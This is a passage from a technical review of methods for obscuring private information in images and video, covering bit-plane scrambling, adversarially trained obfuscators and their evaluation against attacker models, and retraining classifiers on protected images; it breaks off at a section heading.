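*Bit-ViP* (Tanwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) changes pixel values without moving the pixels. A brightness value from 0 to 255 has eight binary digits, so a block of pixels can be split into eight *bit-planes*, each a grid of zeros and ones. The four leading planes carry about 93% of the image's information. Bit-ViP writes each of these four as a product of two matrices, adds random numbers to both matrices and multiplies them again. It then sets every value above the average to one and the rest to zero, which makes the change impossible to reverse exactly.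 Finally, it recombines the planes and adds bounded random noise to every pixel.

Tanwar and colleagues trained a network to recognise actions in two video collections, HMDB51 and UCF101. Its accuracy was 68.7% and 79.1% on original frames, 52.5% and 71.1% with blocks of 5 × 5 pixels, and 41.1% and 56.7% with blocks of 40 × 40. On fully scrambled frames it fell to 11.2% and 14.0%. The method is slow for something meant to run on small devices. A 256 × 256 picture took 81 seconds with the smallest blocks, though about one second with the largest.

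One of the two supports for the privacy claims is a proof of differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for each block. Tanwar and colleagues apply this figure to the whole image, which is justified if two images differ in a single block. But photos of two different people differ in nearly every block, so the $\varepsilon$ values add up. A 200 × 200 frame has 25 blocks of 40 × 40, so the total is $\varepsilon = 12.5$ for each colour channel, which allows a probability to change by a factor of about 270,000. With 5 × 5 blocks the total is 800, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

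The other evidence is a set of measurements, such as how random the pixel values look and how weakly neighbouring pixels correlate, along with a reconstruction attack that failed. Ranke and colleagues warn that such statistics do not establish resistance to reconstruction or recognition. Tanwar and colleagues also exclude attackers who use generative models to fill in plausible detail, and their security tests do not include training a new model to identify the person in the frame. Since a new model can learn the action from these frames, it may be able to learn the identity too.

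### Choosing a fixed method

If the task doesn't need the private region, cropping is the best choice. It removes all the information in the region, and in Meta's tests it lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. A flat patch in the average colour may look less jarring. Blur has few advantages other than appearance.

If the task needs the rough layout of the private region, coarse pixelation is the natural choice. The owner should choose the grid size by training a new attack model at each one, because images may still be recognizable even when the filter can't be reversed. Noise helps only in amounts much larger than the 0.04 Meta tried.

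Keyed scrambling suits an owner who wants to train a model on somebody else's servers and restore the pictures later. It hides the whole frame, not just the parts that a detector finds. Its security depends on nobody finding a successful attack, and its record so far is poor. Using one key for every image makes the scrambled images easiest to learn from and easiest to break, and the model may learn patterns that come from the key rather than the picture. A new key for each image prevents the most damaging attacks but lowers accuracy on detailed photos.

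All these methods are limited, whatever their settings, because they do not take the task into account. Suppose an inspector wants to check whether workers are wearing safety goggles without revealing their ethnicity. Pixelating the face to a single block removes the goggles but leaves the average colour of the face, which is a clue to ethnicity. A finer grid restores the goggles but also the facial features. The inspector needs to choose which details to keep, but block size only controls how much detail survives.

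## Learning a transformation for one task

The safety inspector needs a picture that shows the goggles but not the face, and no blur width or block size produces one. Developers can come closer by training a neural network to obfuscate images for the task. Wu and colleagues published a method that many later teams adapted, and about half of the papers that Ul Amin and colleagues reviewed rely on adversarial learning. The obfuscator can be small enough to run beside a camera. Wu and colleagues built one with three layers and 1.3 million parameters, while their task model has over 70 million parameters and took 45 times as long to process the same test videos.

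### The objective

Write $O$ for the obfuscator, so that the protected image is $X' = O(X)$, and let $T$ be the task model and $A$ an attack model. As before, $U$ is the task label and $S$ the secret. Wu and colleagues look for the $O$ and $T$ that solve

$$\min_{O,\,T}\; L_T\big(T(O(X)),\,U\big) \;+\; \gamma \max_{A \in \mathcal{P}} L_B\big(A(O(X)),\,S\big).$$

$L_T$ is the task loss, which falls as the task model's answers improve. $L_B$ is the leakage, which rises as the attack model $A$ recovers the secret more accurately. $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all possible attack models, and the maximum selects the most successful one. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much task loss is acceptable in exchange for less leakage.

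Nobody can try every attack model, so developers replace $\mathcal{P}$ with one or a few neural networks and train them alongside the obfuscator. A low leakage score during training therefore means only that those networks failed to recover the private information.

### The training loop

Wu and colleagues first prepare the three networks, one after another:

1. They train the obfuscator to reproduce its input, so that it starts as a near-copy.
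2. They attach a task model that has already learned from ordinary video, and train the two together on the task.
3. They freeze both and train the attack model to name the secret from the obfuscator's output.

Starting with a near-copy of the image matters because the task and attack models are usually pretrained on natural images. An obfuscator with random initial parameters would give them noise, and their errors would be little help in training it to keep the right information.

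Training then runs in rounds, each starting with the developers adjusting the obfuscator to lower the task loss plus the weighted leakage. Next they check the task model on held-out videos. If its accuracy is 90% or lower, they train it and the obfuscator together until it recovers. Finally, they check the attack model on the training images and train it further until it is more than 95% accurate. These thresholds keep both networks strong. A weak attack model misclassifies almost any input, so the obfuscator gets no useful signal from it.

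Dave, Chen and Shah (2022), in *SPAct*, measured how much it matters to keep updating the attack model. They trained one obfuscator against a fixed attack model and another against one that trained in every round. The first obfuscator removed only about a third as much private information as the second.

### An unsure attacker

Since a reliably wrong attack model can reveal as much as a right one, Wu and colleagues reward the obfuscator for making it unsure. An attack model gives a probability $p_i$ to each possible value of the secret, and the entropy of those probabilities is

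$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the attack model gives one value all the probability, and highest when it gives every value the same probability. Wu and colleagues set the leakage to $-H$, so the obfuscator learns to make the probabilities more equal. The attack model still trains on the true labels, so the two models have different objectives.

Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, achieve the same result in a different way. They train the obfuscator as if the correct answer were the opposite of the attack model's current prediction. If the attack model favours "yes", the obfuscator pushes it towards "no", and the target flips once the prediction crosses 50%. The prediction therefore ends up staying near 50%.

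They compared flipped labels with the standard loss, which rewards wrong answers, on photographs of places. One obfuscator had to hide whether a photo showed an army base and keep whether it showed an airport terminal, and another did the reverse. During training, both losses held the attack model's accuracy to between 50% and 54%, where 50% is chance, and the standard loss did slightly better. They then fixed the obfuscators and trained new attack models on the output until these stopped improving. The new models reached 84% accuracy against the standard loss, but 65% and 74% against flipped labels, compared with 98% and 97% on the original photos.

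### The weight and the blank image

With entropy as the measure, the weight can be read as an exchange rate. Wu and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ in an experiment with 8 actions to recognise and 13 pairs of people to hide. Suppose first that the obfuscator does nothing, the task model is perfect and the attack model is certain. Both terms are zero, so the total is zero. Now suppose that it outputs a blank image. The task model has to guess among 8 actions, which costs $\ln 8 = 2.08$. The attack model has to guess among 13 pairs, an entropy of $\ln 13 = 2.56$. The total is

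$$2.08 - 2 \times 2.56 \approx -3.05,$$

so the objective rates a blank image well above an untouched one. An image that showed the action perfectly and hid the pair completely would score better still, at about $-5.13$. But training moves in small steps and can slide into the blank solution on the way. The rule about 90% task accuracy works against this. So does an extra penalty that Wu and colleagues added in this experiment for straying too far from the original pixels.

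Pittaluga and colleagues observed this collapse. Inner layers of the obfuscator got stuck at constant values, after which the error signal vanished and training could not recover. The usual remedy, batch normalisation, rescales a layer's outputs so that they vary by a set amount across a group of images and across positions in the image. The obfuscator could still satisfy this with a fixed pattern that varied between positions but was the same for every photo, and three quarters of its output values ended up constant. Normalising each position separately, so that its value has to differ between photos, prevented the collapse in all their runs. They also had to remove the adjustable offsets that networks normally include in each layer.

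A privacy weight that is too low is harder to notice. The task model does well and the protected images look strange, but a better attacker could still recover the private information.

### Restarting attackers and using several

Overfitting to one attacker is harder to notice than collapse because all the training metrics look good. The obfuscator exploits a weakness of the particular attack model it is trained against, so that model's score falls to chance, but another model without the weakness can still recover the secret.

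Wu and colleagues use two remedies. The first is to reset the attack model to random parameters every 100 rounds and retrain it against the current obfuscator until it is strong again. The second is to train against several attack models at once, with the obfuscator training in each round only against the one most confident about the secret. For variety, they used up to 18 versions of MobileNet, a compact image classifier, in different sizes.

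They tested both on the SBU Kinect Interaction Dataset, a set of short videos of two people interacting, for example by pushing each other. The task is to recognise which of 8 actions takes place, and the secret is which of 13 pairs of actors appears. After training, they fixed each obfuscator and trained ten new attack models on its output. Eight were pretrained on ImageNet photos and two started from random parameters. Their rule was to judge each obfuscator by the most accurate of its ten attack models.

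| Attack models in training | Restarted | Action accuracy | Most accurate of ten fresh attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 83.2% | 73.6% |
| 18 | no | 82.6% | 64.2% |
| 1 | yes | 81.7% | 60.5% |
| 12 | yes | 83.5% | 57.8% |
| 16 | yes | 82.6% | 42.5% |
| 18 | yes | 82.3% | 50.6% |

Restarting a single attack model helped more than adding 17 others. Doing both helped most and barely affected task performance. But the improvement is not steady. With 12 restarted attack models, nine of the ten fresh attackers scored 45% or less but the tenth scored 57.8%, so testing only those nine would have made the obfuscator look much safer than it was.

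The main result of Wu and colleagues has the same problem. They describe the version with 18 attack models as the best, with 82.3% action accuracy and 41.8% identity accuracy. The 41.8% comes from one of the MobileNets, but their detailed results show that another fresh attacker, a ResNet, reached 50.6%, so by their own rule the version with 16 was better. With either version, the attackers did far better than chance, which is about 8% for 13 pairs.

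An attack model identified the pair of actors 98.9% of the time in the original videos. Its accuracy was still 90.3% after the frames were shrunk by a factor of 28 in each direction, and 60.9% after they were shrunk by a factor of 56. Cropping out the faces barely reduced identification, because the actors can be recognized by their body shapes and clothes, and each actor wears the same clothes in every video. Cropping out whole bodies hid the identities but also removed much of what the task model needs. The learned obfuscator is clearly better than these fixed methods, but it still does not reliably hide who is in the picture.

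### Task and privacy labels from different collections

This training method needs both task labels and privacy labels, and few datasets have both, so Wu and colleagues trained one obfuscator on two datasets at once. UCF-101 has videos of 101 kinds of action but no privacy labels. VISPR has 22,167 photos labelled with 68 private attributes, such as race, occupation and partial nudity, but no action labels. They trained the obfuscator with the task model on the videos and with the attack models on the photos.

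The method assumes that an attribute looks alike in VISPR and in the videos. To check, Wu and colleagues ran a network trained on VISPR over the videos and inspected the results by eye. They kept the 17 attributes that the network found often, and chose from these a subset of 7 that matter most in a home.

Wu and colleagues scored the attackers by class-wise mean average precision (cMAP). For each attribute, average precision measures how well a model ranks the pictures that have the attribute above those that don't, and cMAP is the mean over all attributes. When the obfuscator trained against four attack models with restarts, the best fresh attacker scored 62.1% on the 17 attributes, compared with 66.7% when it trained against one attack model without restarts. On the 7 attributes, the best attacker's score fell from 40.7% to 34.5%. Action accuracy changed by less than a percentage point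 on both. These gains are modest, and Wu and colleagues measured them on photos, although the aim is to protect the people in the videos.

### Hiding a named attribute

The choice of secret affects what the obfuscator removes. Pittaluga and colleagues hide one named attribute, a type of place, and their experiments show that the results depend heavily on what the obfuscator must keep. The table gives the accuracy of new models trained on the output of obfuscators that all hide "army base". Chance is 50% in every column.

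| Scenes the obfuscator had to keep | Army base (hidden) | Airport terminal | Alley | Airfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 98.3% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| None named, output only has to vary | 75.4% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 89.6% |
| Airport terminal | 65.3% | 91.6% | 75.1% | 83.6% |
| Airport terminal, alley | 71.7% | 93.0% | 91.2% | 89.7% |
| Airport terminal, alley, airfield | 80.7% | 93.9% | 89.0% | 96.7% |

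Telling the obfuscator to preserve one scene made its output more useful and more private than asking only for varied output. Each additional scene to preserve made the army base easier to detect. The damage to other scenes also depended on which scene was being hidden. Airfields can be recognised from many separate clues, so an obfuscator has to remove a great deal to hide them. Even then, attackers found airfields 81% of the time, and accuracy on car showrooms, which the obfuscator was not meant to hide, fell from 96% to 57%.

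*InfoScrub* (Wang, Orekondy and Fritz, 2021) is meant for people who post photos of themselves online, so the result has to look like a normal photo. Utility here means image quality, not accuracy on a named task. The system first changes the chosen attribute to its opposite, for instance by giving a clean-shaven man a beard, and leaves the rest of the face alone. Because an attacker who knew about this change could work out the original attribute, a second stage mixes the original and changed photos pixel by pixel, and a network chooses the proportions that make the attribute as ambiguous as possible.

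Across ten attributes of celebrity faces, the average uncertainty of the attribute predictions rose from 0.2 to 0.81 bits, where 1 bit means complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. A model that is about 97% sure has an entropy of 0.2 bits, and one that is about 75% sure has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the predictions still favored one answer. Uncertainty is also a weaker test than accuracy, since a model may be unsure only because it has never seen a blended face.

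### Hiding the picture as well as the attribute

An attacker may want to recover the original picture, not just a fact about it. In *DeepObfuscator*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2019; a different team from VisualMixer's) found that defending against one kind of attack doesn't stop the other. When they trained an obfuscator only to prevent reconstruction, the recovered faces were unrecognisable, but a classifier could still tell the person's sex 93.7% of the time. When they trained it only to hide sex, the reconstructed faces were clear enough to identify people.

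Their system therefore has two attack models, one that predicts private attributes and one that rebuilds the picture. It is the first half of a classifier, running on a phone, and it sends out a block of numbers instead of an image. Training repeats a cycle of four batches of pictures:

1. The obfuscator trains against the reconstruction model. The reward is for reconstructions that resemble random noise and differ from the original.
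2. The obfuscator trains against the attribute model.
3. Both attack models train on the obfuscator's current output.
4. The task model trains on that output, to recover lost accuracy.

In a test on celebrity faces, the task was to detect smiling and the attribute to hide was sex. The similarity between reconstructed and original pictures fell from 0.95 to 0.32 (1 means identical). Forty volunteers tried to match reconstructions to one of four photos and were right 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 58.9% for sex but stayed at 91.5% for smiling. Raising the weight on attribute privacy tenfold lowered accuracy by another three points for sex and two for smiling. Adding a second task, detecting high cheekbones, raised the accuracy for sex to 64.0%, the same pattern as in the scene experiments. Processing took about a tenth of a second per picture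 on the phone.

Li and colleagues also tried to hide the identities of 26 drivers while letting a model recognise what each was doing at the wheel. Accuracy in recognising behaviour fell from 98.3% to 95.5%. Accuracy in identifying drivers fell from nearly 100% to 30.4%, still well above the 4% expected by chance.

### Adding noise, and a check on the results

A learned obfuscator usually gives the same output every time it sees the same image, and small differences between outputs can still carry traces of the private information. *Noisy Adversarial Representation Learning for Effective and Efficient Image Obfuscation* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the obfuscator's output during training to mask these traces. The noise has to be strong enough to hide them without ruining accuracy on the task, and the best amount differed between datasets and networks.

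They compared their obfuscators, a smaller and a larger one, with earlier methods, including DeepObfuscator and MaxEnt, which rewards uncertainty in the attack model, as Wu and colleagues' method does. The table covers two experiments on faces. One hides race and keeps age group, and the other hides whether the mouth is open and keeps whether the person is smiling.

| Method | Race (hidden) | Age group (task) | Mouth open (hidden) | Smiling (task) |
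|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 63.6% | 55.5% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
| DeepObfuscator | 53.1% | 50.4% | 94.1% | 92.0% |
| MaxEnt | 23.4% | 53.8% | 80.8% | 93.3% |
| Jeong and colleagues, smaller | 20.7% | 52.6% | 77.0% | 91.6% |
| Jeong and colleagues, larger | 20.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 91.6% |

DeepObfuscator hid almost nothing here, unlike in the results Li and colleagues report. A likely reason is that its loss rewards making the attack model wrong rather than uncertain. The same loss failed for Pittaluga and colleagues once new attackers could train. But the methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

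The 57.4% in the last row understates what leaks, although it looks like the best result in the table. An open mouth and a smile tend to occur together, and Jeong and colleagues give the strength of the association as 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. If about half of the photos show each attribute, the two labels agree in about 77% of photos. As in the two-label example, an attacker can repeat the task model's answer. With 8.4% task errors and 23.4% disagreement between the labels, that answer is right at least 68% of the time. The attack model scored eleven points below this attack, which needs no training, so it did not capture information that the task model was extracting from the same data. The same calculation can easily check any published result where the task and the secret are related.

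### Training without privacy labels

Privacy labels take a lot of work to produce. Wu and colleagues later labelled a collection by hand, but it covered only 515 videos. Developers also have to decide in advance which private attributes to label, and the obfuscator may leave any others unchanged. Dave and colleagues avoid both problems by training the attack model to tell whether two frames come from the same video.

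The attack model turns each frame into a list of numbers. Write $z_i$ and $z_i'$ for two frames of video $i$, and let $h(u,v)$ be a similarity score that is large when two lists point in the same direction. The loss for video $i$ is

$$L_B^i = -\log \frac{h(z_i, z_i')}{\sum_{j \neq i} h(z_i, z_j) + \sum_{j} h(z_i, z_j')},$$

where $j$ runs over the videos in the batch. It is small when the two frames of one video resemble each other more than they resemble frames of other videos. The attack model trains to lower it and the obfuscator to raise it. Frames of one video have the same people, clothes, furniture and lighting, so the obfuscator can only win by removing these. The action unfolds over many frames, and the task loss protects it.

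On UCF-101 and VISPR, the obfuscator trained without privacy labels lowered action accuracy from 62.3% to 62.0% and the attackers' cMAP from 64.4% to 57.4%. A later version of the method of Wu and colleagues, which trains the obfuscator with privacy labels, lowered cMAP slightly further, to 55.3%. But the label-free obfuscator did better on attributes that neither had met in training, holding attackers to 47.1% compared with 49.6% for the label-based one. Its advantage was larger when the unseen private information was very different from what the label-based obfuscator had learned to hide. After the label-based obfuscator was trained to hide the type of scene, attackers recognised objects with a cMAP of 6.4%, compared with 1.4% for the label-free one and 11.9% on the original videos.

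Dave and colleagues also tried training the obfuscator against an attack model that uses movement as well as single frames. This hid slightly more private information, but action accuracy fell by almost six points because the task model needs movement. Their obfuscator is therefore not designed to hide private information in movement, such as a person's gait.

### Video obfuscators since 2025

The small losses in these experiments are partly due to weak task models. *Privacy Beyond Pixels* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) tested both obfuscators with a stronger network that recognises 90.3% of UCF-101 actions on original video. Its accuracy fell to 75.8% on video protected by either obfuscator. A network that scores 62% on originals probably never used the detail that the obfuscators remove. Both obfuscators are also narrowly fitted to their task. In the same test, the score for marking when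 an action starts and ends in a long video fell from 25.3 to about 16.

Their own method leaves the video unaltered and adds a small network behind a frozen video model. This network modifies the features, the list of numbers that the model computes from a clip, before anyone stores or shares them. The attack model compares frames as in SPAct, and an additional loss keeps the altered features close to the originals. That loss was essential for any task missing from training. Without it, action recognition stayed at 73%, but the score for timing actions fell from 60.8 to 3.8. With the same network as before, UCF-101 accuracy was 90.1% and the attackers' cMAP on VISPR fell from 63.6% to 41.1%. The drawback is that the unprotected video has to reach the video model first, so the method suits a camera owner who runs that model and shares only its output. In tests, an attacker with full access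 to the added network also undid about half of the protection.

Fioresi and colleagues report the cMAP of random guessing, which most papers leave out. It is 58.3% on VP-HMDB51, a dataset covering 51 kinds of action, with labels for five private attributes. Their method lowers the attackers' cMAP on this dataset from 76.4% to 70.5%, a relative drop of 8% that covers a third of the distance to chance.

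Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy*, choose which pieces of a video to delete. They cut it into small blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, and train a transformer with two summary outputs, one for the action and one for the private attributes. Each output gives every block an attention weight, a number for how strongly it draws on that block. The score of block $i$ is

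$$s_i = \alpha_i^{\text{action}} - 0.5\,\alpha_i^{\text{private}},$$

and the network drops the lowest-scoring tenth at three points along the way, which leaves about 73% of the blocks. It merges the dropped blocks into a single weighted average, so a trace of them survives.

With this setting, action accuracy on VP-HMDB51 fell from 81.1% to 79.6% and the attackers' cMAP fell from 76.6% to 70.3%, again about a third of the way to chance. Dropping a fifth of the blocks each time brought the cMAP down to 60.3%, near chance, but action accuracy fell to 69.0%, and to 60.1% when three tenths were dropped. The trade-off was much better on the larger VP-UCF101, where the cMAP was 60.3% and action accuracy fell by four points.

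Aslam and colleagues present this as a large improvement on the methods of Wu and Dave, which in their comparison lose about 23 points of action accuracy on VP-UCF101. The comparison is unfair because it mixes results from different networks. The accuracies listed for the older methods, 62.1% and 62.0%, were published by Dave and colleagues for a network that scored only 62.3% on untouched video, but Aslam and colleagues subtract them from the 84.9% of a stronger network. Fioresi and colleagues, who used one network throughout, measured a loss of about 14 points.

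They also tested the obfuscator on a dataset it had not been trained on, a test that fewer than 15% of the papers reviewed by Ul Amin and colleagues include. When they trained it on VP-UCF101 and tested it on VP-HMDB51, it held the attackers' cMAP to 59.3% and lowered action accuracy by under two points. When they trained it on the smaller VP-HMDB51 and tested it on VP-UCF101, the attackers' cMAP was 69.8% and action accuracy fell from 92.2% to 79.8%.

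*StablePrivacy* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace each person's whole body with an invented one. A classifier will detect sex and skin colour in the invented body too, so the paper argues that the usual tests, which count any detectable attribute as a leak, do not apply. This is a fair objection to those tests, but the invented body can still copy the real person's sex or build. A suitable test would therefore compare the attributes of the two bodies.

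## Retraining the recognition model on protected images

A learned obfuscator usually comes with a task model that has adapted to its output. An owner who blurs or scrambles pictures often has only a model trained on ordinary ones, which tends to do badly on protected images even when they still contain the information it needs. In a house-number test by Mahloujifar and colleagues, a model trained on pixelated photos read about twice as many pixelated digits correctly as one trained on clean photos. Pixelation removed the same detail in both cases, so most of the gap comes from training.

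### Why an ordinary model fails

Shuffling or blurring an image disrupts a convolutional network from its first layer, where small filters slide across the picture and many of them compare neighbouring pixels. The simplest subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. For a row with the brightness values 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200, it gives 0, 0, 190, 0, 0, a single strong response at the edge of an object. If the same pixels are shuffled into the order 10, 200, 10, 200, 200, 10, the filter gives 190, −190, 190, 0, −190. It now responds almost everywhere, even though no information is lost, since anyone who knows the original order can restore it. Blur might turn the original row into 10, 48, 86, 124, 162, 200, and the filter then gives 38 five times, with no response that stands out.

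Many networks also rescale the output $a$ of each filter to

$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation of that output over the training images. Suppose that $\mu$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 20 on ordinary photos. If noise raises the typical output to 80, the next layer receives values around 4, although in training it received values around 1. Developers can recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from protected images without any labels, and this is cheap enough to try first. It restores the usual scale, but the filters still respond to edges that aren't there.

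Later layers combine these responses into textures and then into parts, such as a wheel or an ear, and the last layer must pick a class for any input. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and three networks trained on ordinary photos on twelve kinds of distorted picture. Under strong random noise, one network, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" for almost every picture. Such a lopsided spread of answers is a useful warning sign because an owner can notice it without knowing the right answers.

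A small mismatch can also ruin the result. When a fixed key shuffles the pixels of every patch in the same way, a vision transformer needs only a different matrix in its first layer, and the later layers could stay as they are. Without that change, the later layers receive meaningless input.

### Four pairings of training and test images

A developer can separate this mismatch from a real loss of information by measuring four accuracies. Write $a_{op}$ for the accuracy of a model trained on originals and tested on protected images, and likewise $a_{oo}$, $a_{pp}$ and $a_{po}$. The loss that the owner of a frozen model sees then splits into two parts:

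$$a_{oo}-a_{op} \;=\; (a_{pp}-a_{op}) \;+\; (a_{oo}-a_{pp}).$$

Retraining recovers the first part, but the second remains, either because the protected images lack the information or because the network can't learn to use it. The fourth accuracy, $a_{po}$, matters to anyone who trains a model on a released collection of protected images and then uses it on images from ordinary cameras.

Few studies measure all four. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) lists four earlier comparisons of anonymisation methods. Three of them trained models on anonymised images and tested them on originals, and one tested ready-made models on anonymised images. The two designs measure different things, so *DeepPrivacy2* (2022), which presents a tool for replacing people with generated ones, reports their results separately.

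In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues measured all four. They found 562,626 faces in ImageNet, blurred them, and trained 15 kinds of network on the result. The figures are top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

| Trained on | Tested on originals | Tested on face-blurred images |
|---|---|---|
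| Originals | 89.1% | 89.9% (ready-made networks that score 90.7% on originals) |
| Face-blurred images | 88.4% | 88.6% |

The top right figure comes from 24 networks that other people had trained, so only the drop from 90.7% is comparable with the rest. Before rounding, the drop is 0.7 points without retraining and 0.4 points with it. Retraining recovered a little under half of this very small loss, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by 0.7 points.

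As in Meta's tests, the gaps are tiny because few ImageNet labels depend on faces. Only 17% of the pictures contain one, and three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of people. Stronger distortions produce much larger gaps. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks to sort pictures into 16 classes, where chance is 6.25%. A network trained on ordinary photos scored close to chance on pictures with random noise added to every pixel, while one trained on that noise scored above 70%. For each distortion they also tested with people, the network trained on it was more accurate than the people.

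The gain from retraining did not carry over to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like the first kind of noise to a person, but networks trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. A model retrained for one filter therefore may not work with another.

### Training on protected images for use on ordinary ones

Training on altered images and testing on unaltered ones (the lower left cell of the earlier table) was harmless in ImageNet but can greatly reduce accuracy elsewhere. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, altered only the people in the training pictures and tested the models on unaltered pictures. The table below gives average precision, from 0 to 100, for outlining people in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and for marking body joints in COCO, a set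 of everyday photos.

| Treatment in training | Outlining people (Cityscapes) | Body joints (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 65.2 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 53.5 |
| Faces replaced by generated ones | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Whole bodies blurred | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Whole bodies painted grey | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Whole bodies replaced by generated ones | 20.3 | 15.6 |

Hukkelås and Lindseth attribute the losses on COCO to the model learning blur as a sign of a human body. The model got worse at locating people as well as facial keypoints. By the same reasoning, a detector trained on blurred bodies would look for blurred patches and find none on an ordinary street. It might do very well on blurred images, but Hukkelås and Lindseth did not test that.

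Face blurring did no harm in the street scenes because few faces are visible there. A face detector found a face on 25% of the people in Cityscapes, compared with 64% in COCO. *R-LiViT* (2025) introduces a dataset of roadside traffic recordings, with people and vehicles anonymised to comply with European law, and reports a similarly small effect. Detectors were fine-tuned on either the original or the anonymised images and tested on originals. For finding people, Faster R-CNN scored 37.65 after training on originals and 37.55 after training on anonymised images, while YOLOv8 scored 34.59 and 34.67. These differences are no larger than the spread between training runs.

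Raynal and colleagues, whose scheme blends pairs of photos, also tested on the original photos, with a view to clients who pay a cloud service to train a model and then use it on ordinary pictures. The table gives fuller results from their cats-and-dogs test. Pictures with a privacy score above about 0.66 are generally unrecognisable to people.

| Treatment in training | Privacy score | Accuracy, random pairs | Accuracy, pairs of the same class |
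|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.35% | 93.35% |
| Blended 3:1 | 0.14 | 92.75% | 92.45% |
| Noise, blended 3:1 | 0.65 | 91.30% | 88.94% |
| Noise, blended 1:1 | 0.72 | 69.00% | 81.85% |
| Shuffled in 8 × 8 windows, blended 3:1 | 0.63 | 80.45% | 84.95% |
| Shuffled in 8 × 8 windows, blended 1:1 | 0.70 | 69.20% | 83.90% |

The privacy scores are for random pairs. The 1:1 blends do badly with random pairs because an image that is half cat and half dog is randomly given one of the two labels. Blending cats only with cats avoids this problem.

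Performance fell by two points with the noisy 3:1 blends and by over thirty with blurred bodies. A likely reason is that Raynal and colleagues treated every picture the same way, so the treatment gave no clue to the class, whereas Hukkelås and Lindseth altered exactly the objects that the model had to find. A developer who must blur people could test this explanation by also blurring random patches of road and wall, which would make the blur useless as a clue to where people are.

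The blended pictures are good for training but not for queries. To test an attack, Raynal and colleagues trained a network on protected pictures from ten classes and had it label other protected pictures. It got 73% right with no protection, 67% after pixelation, and between 19% and 23% when blending was added. An owner who sent blended pictures to the service to be classified would face the same low accuracy.

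### Training from scratch

The simplest procedure is to start from random parameters and train on protected images only. Ranke and colleagues recommend it for comparing schemes, because a model pretrained on natural photos may not be a useful starting point for scrambled ones. Their ResNet-34, trained on 416-pixel-wide pictures of 15 kinds of animal, reached 87.00% accuracy on the originals. It reached 57.10% when trained on images with a Gaussian blur of 70 pixels, where chance is 6.67%. By the formula for blur, this setting leaves 57% of the strength of a pattern as wide as the picture, 11% of one half as wide, and practically nothing of one a quarter as wide, so the network had little more than a few blurred patches of colour to use. Accuracy fell to 27.75% when the pixels were shuffled across the entire picture, which leaves only the colours.

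These losses come from missing information, but a loss after retraining can also come from the network. In *Block-wise Scrambled Image Recognition Using Adaptation Network* (2020), Madono, Tanaka and colleagues scrambled small photos with the extended Tanaka scheme, which anyone with the key can reverse exactly. A strong classifier trained from scratch on the scrambled photos got 67.10% right, against 96.70% on the originals. The scrambling removed no information, but accuracy still fell by almost 30 percentage points because the network's filters rely on neighbouring pixels belonging together.

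Training from scratch goes wrong in two ways that need different remedies. If the training data is too small, accuracy is high on the training images and low on new ones. If the network has learned the key, accuracy is high on both, and only a test set scrambled with a different key can reveal the problem. Ranke and colleagues saw this with a network that reassembles scrambled pictures, which did well until they tested it with a new key and its accuracy fell towards chance.

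### Fine-tuning a trained model

Fine-tuning starts from the parameters of an existing model and continues training, in small steps, on protected images. It suits mild protection and small collections of labelled pictures. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models to recognise 397 kinds of scene in unprotected photos. Accuracy was 36.9% when training started from random parameters and 55.0% when the model had first been trained on ImageNet. Pretraining on face-blurred ImageNet also gave 55.0%, so blurring the faces in the pretraining data did not reduce accuracy here.

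When fine-tuning a model on protected images, the early layers most need to change, because the mismatch with the original training images begins in the first layer. The usual shortcut of freezing the early layers and training only the last ones works when the classes are new and the images are ordinary.

Heavy scrambling can make the pretrained parameters useless or even harmful. Developers can check for this by training the same network from random parameters on the same protected images. If it does equally well, pretraining didn't help. Fine-tuning can also erase the model's ability to recognize ordinary images, and developers notice this only if they keep testing on the originals during training. Hirose and colleagues successfully fine-tuned a vision transformer on images that were each protected with a new pixel key.

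### Training on originals and protected images together

An owner may need one model for both original and protected images, for instance while half of the cameras still lack an obfuscator. For each training picture, the developers then randomly use either the original or the protected version. Geirhos and colleagues applied the same method to several distortions, choosing one or none for each picture. A single network reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image it was trained on.

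The network trained on several distortions did no better on distortions it had not been trained on. When Geirhos and colleagues left one of the two kinds of noise out of the training, accuracy on that noise was between 11% and 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it. Adding random noise when training networks on other distortions seemed to help a little, but those networks also trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the longer training explains much of the gain.

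When a model is trained on both original and protected images, a single accuracy figure can hide poor performance on the protected ones. If the model classifies 95% of the originals and 55% of the protected images correctly, its average accuracy over equal numbers of each is 75%. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy separately for each filter and strength in use. They also need to protect the same share of training images in every class. If mostly pictures of people are blurred, for example, the model will learn that a blurred picture probably shows a person.

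### A small network in front of the classifier

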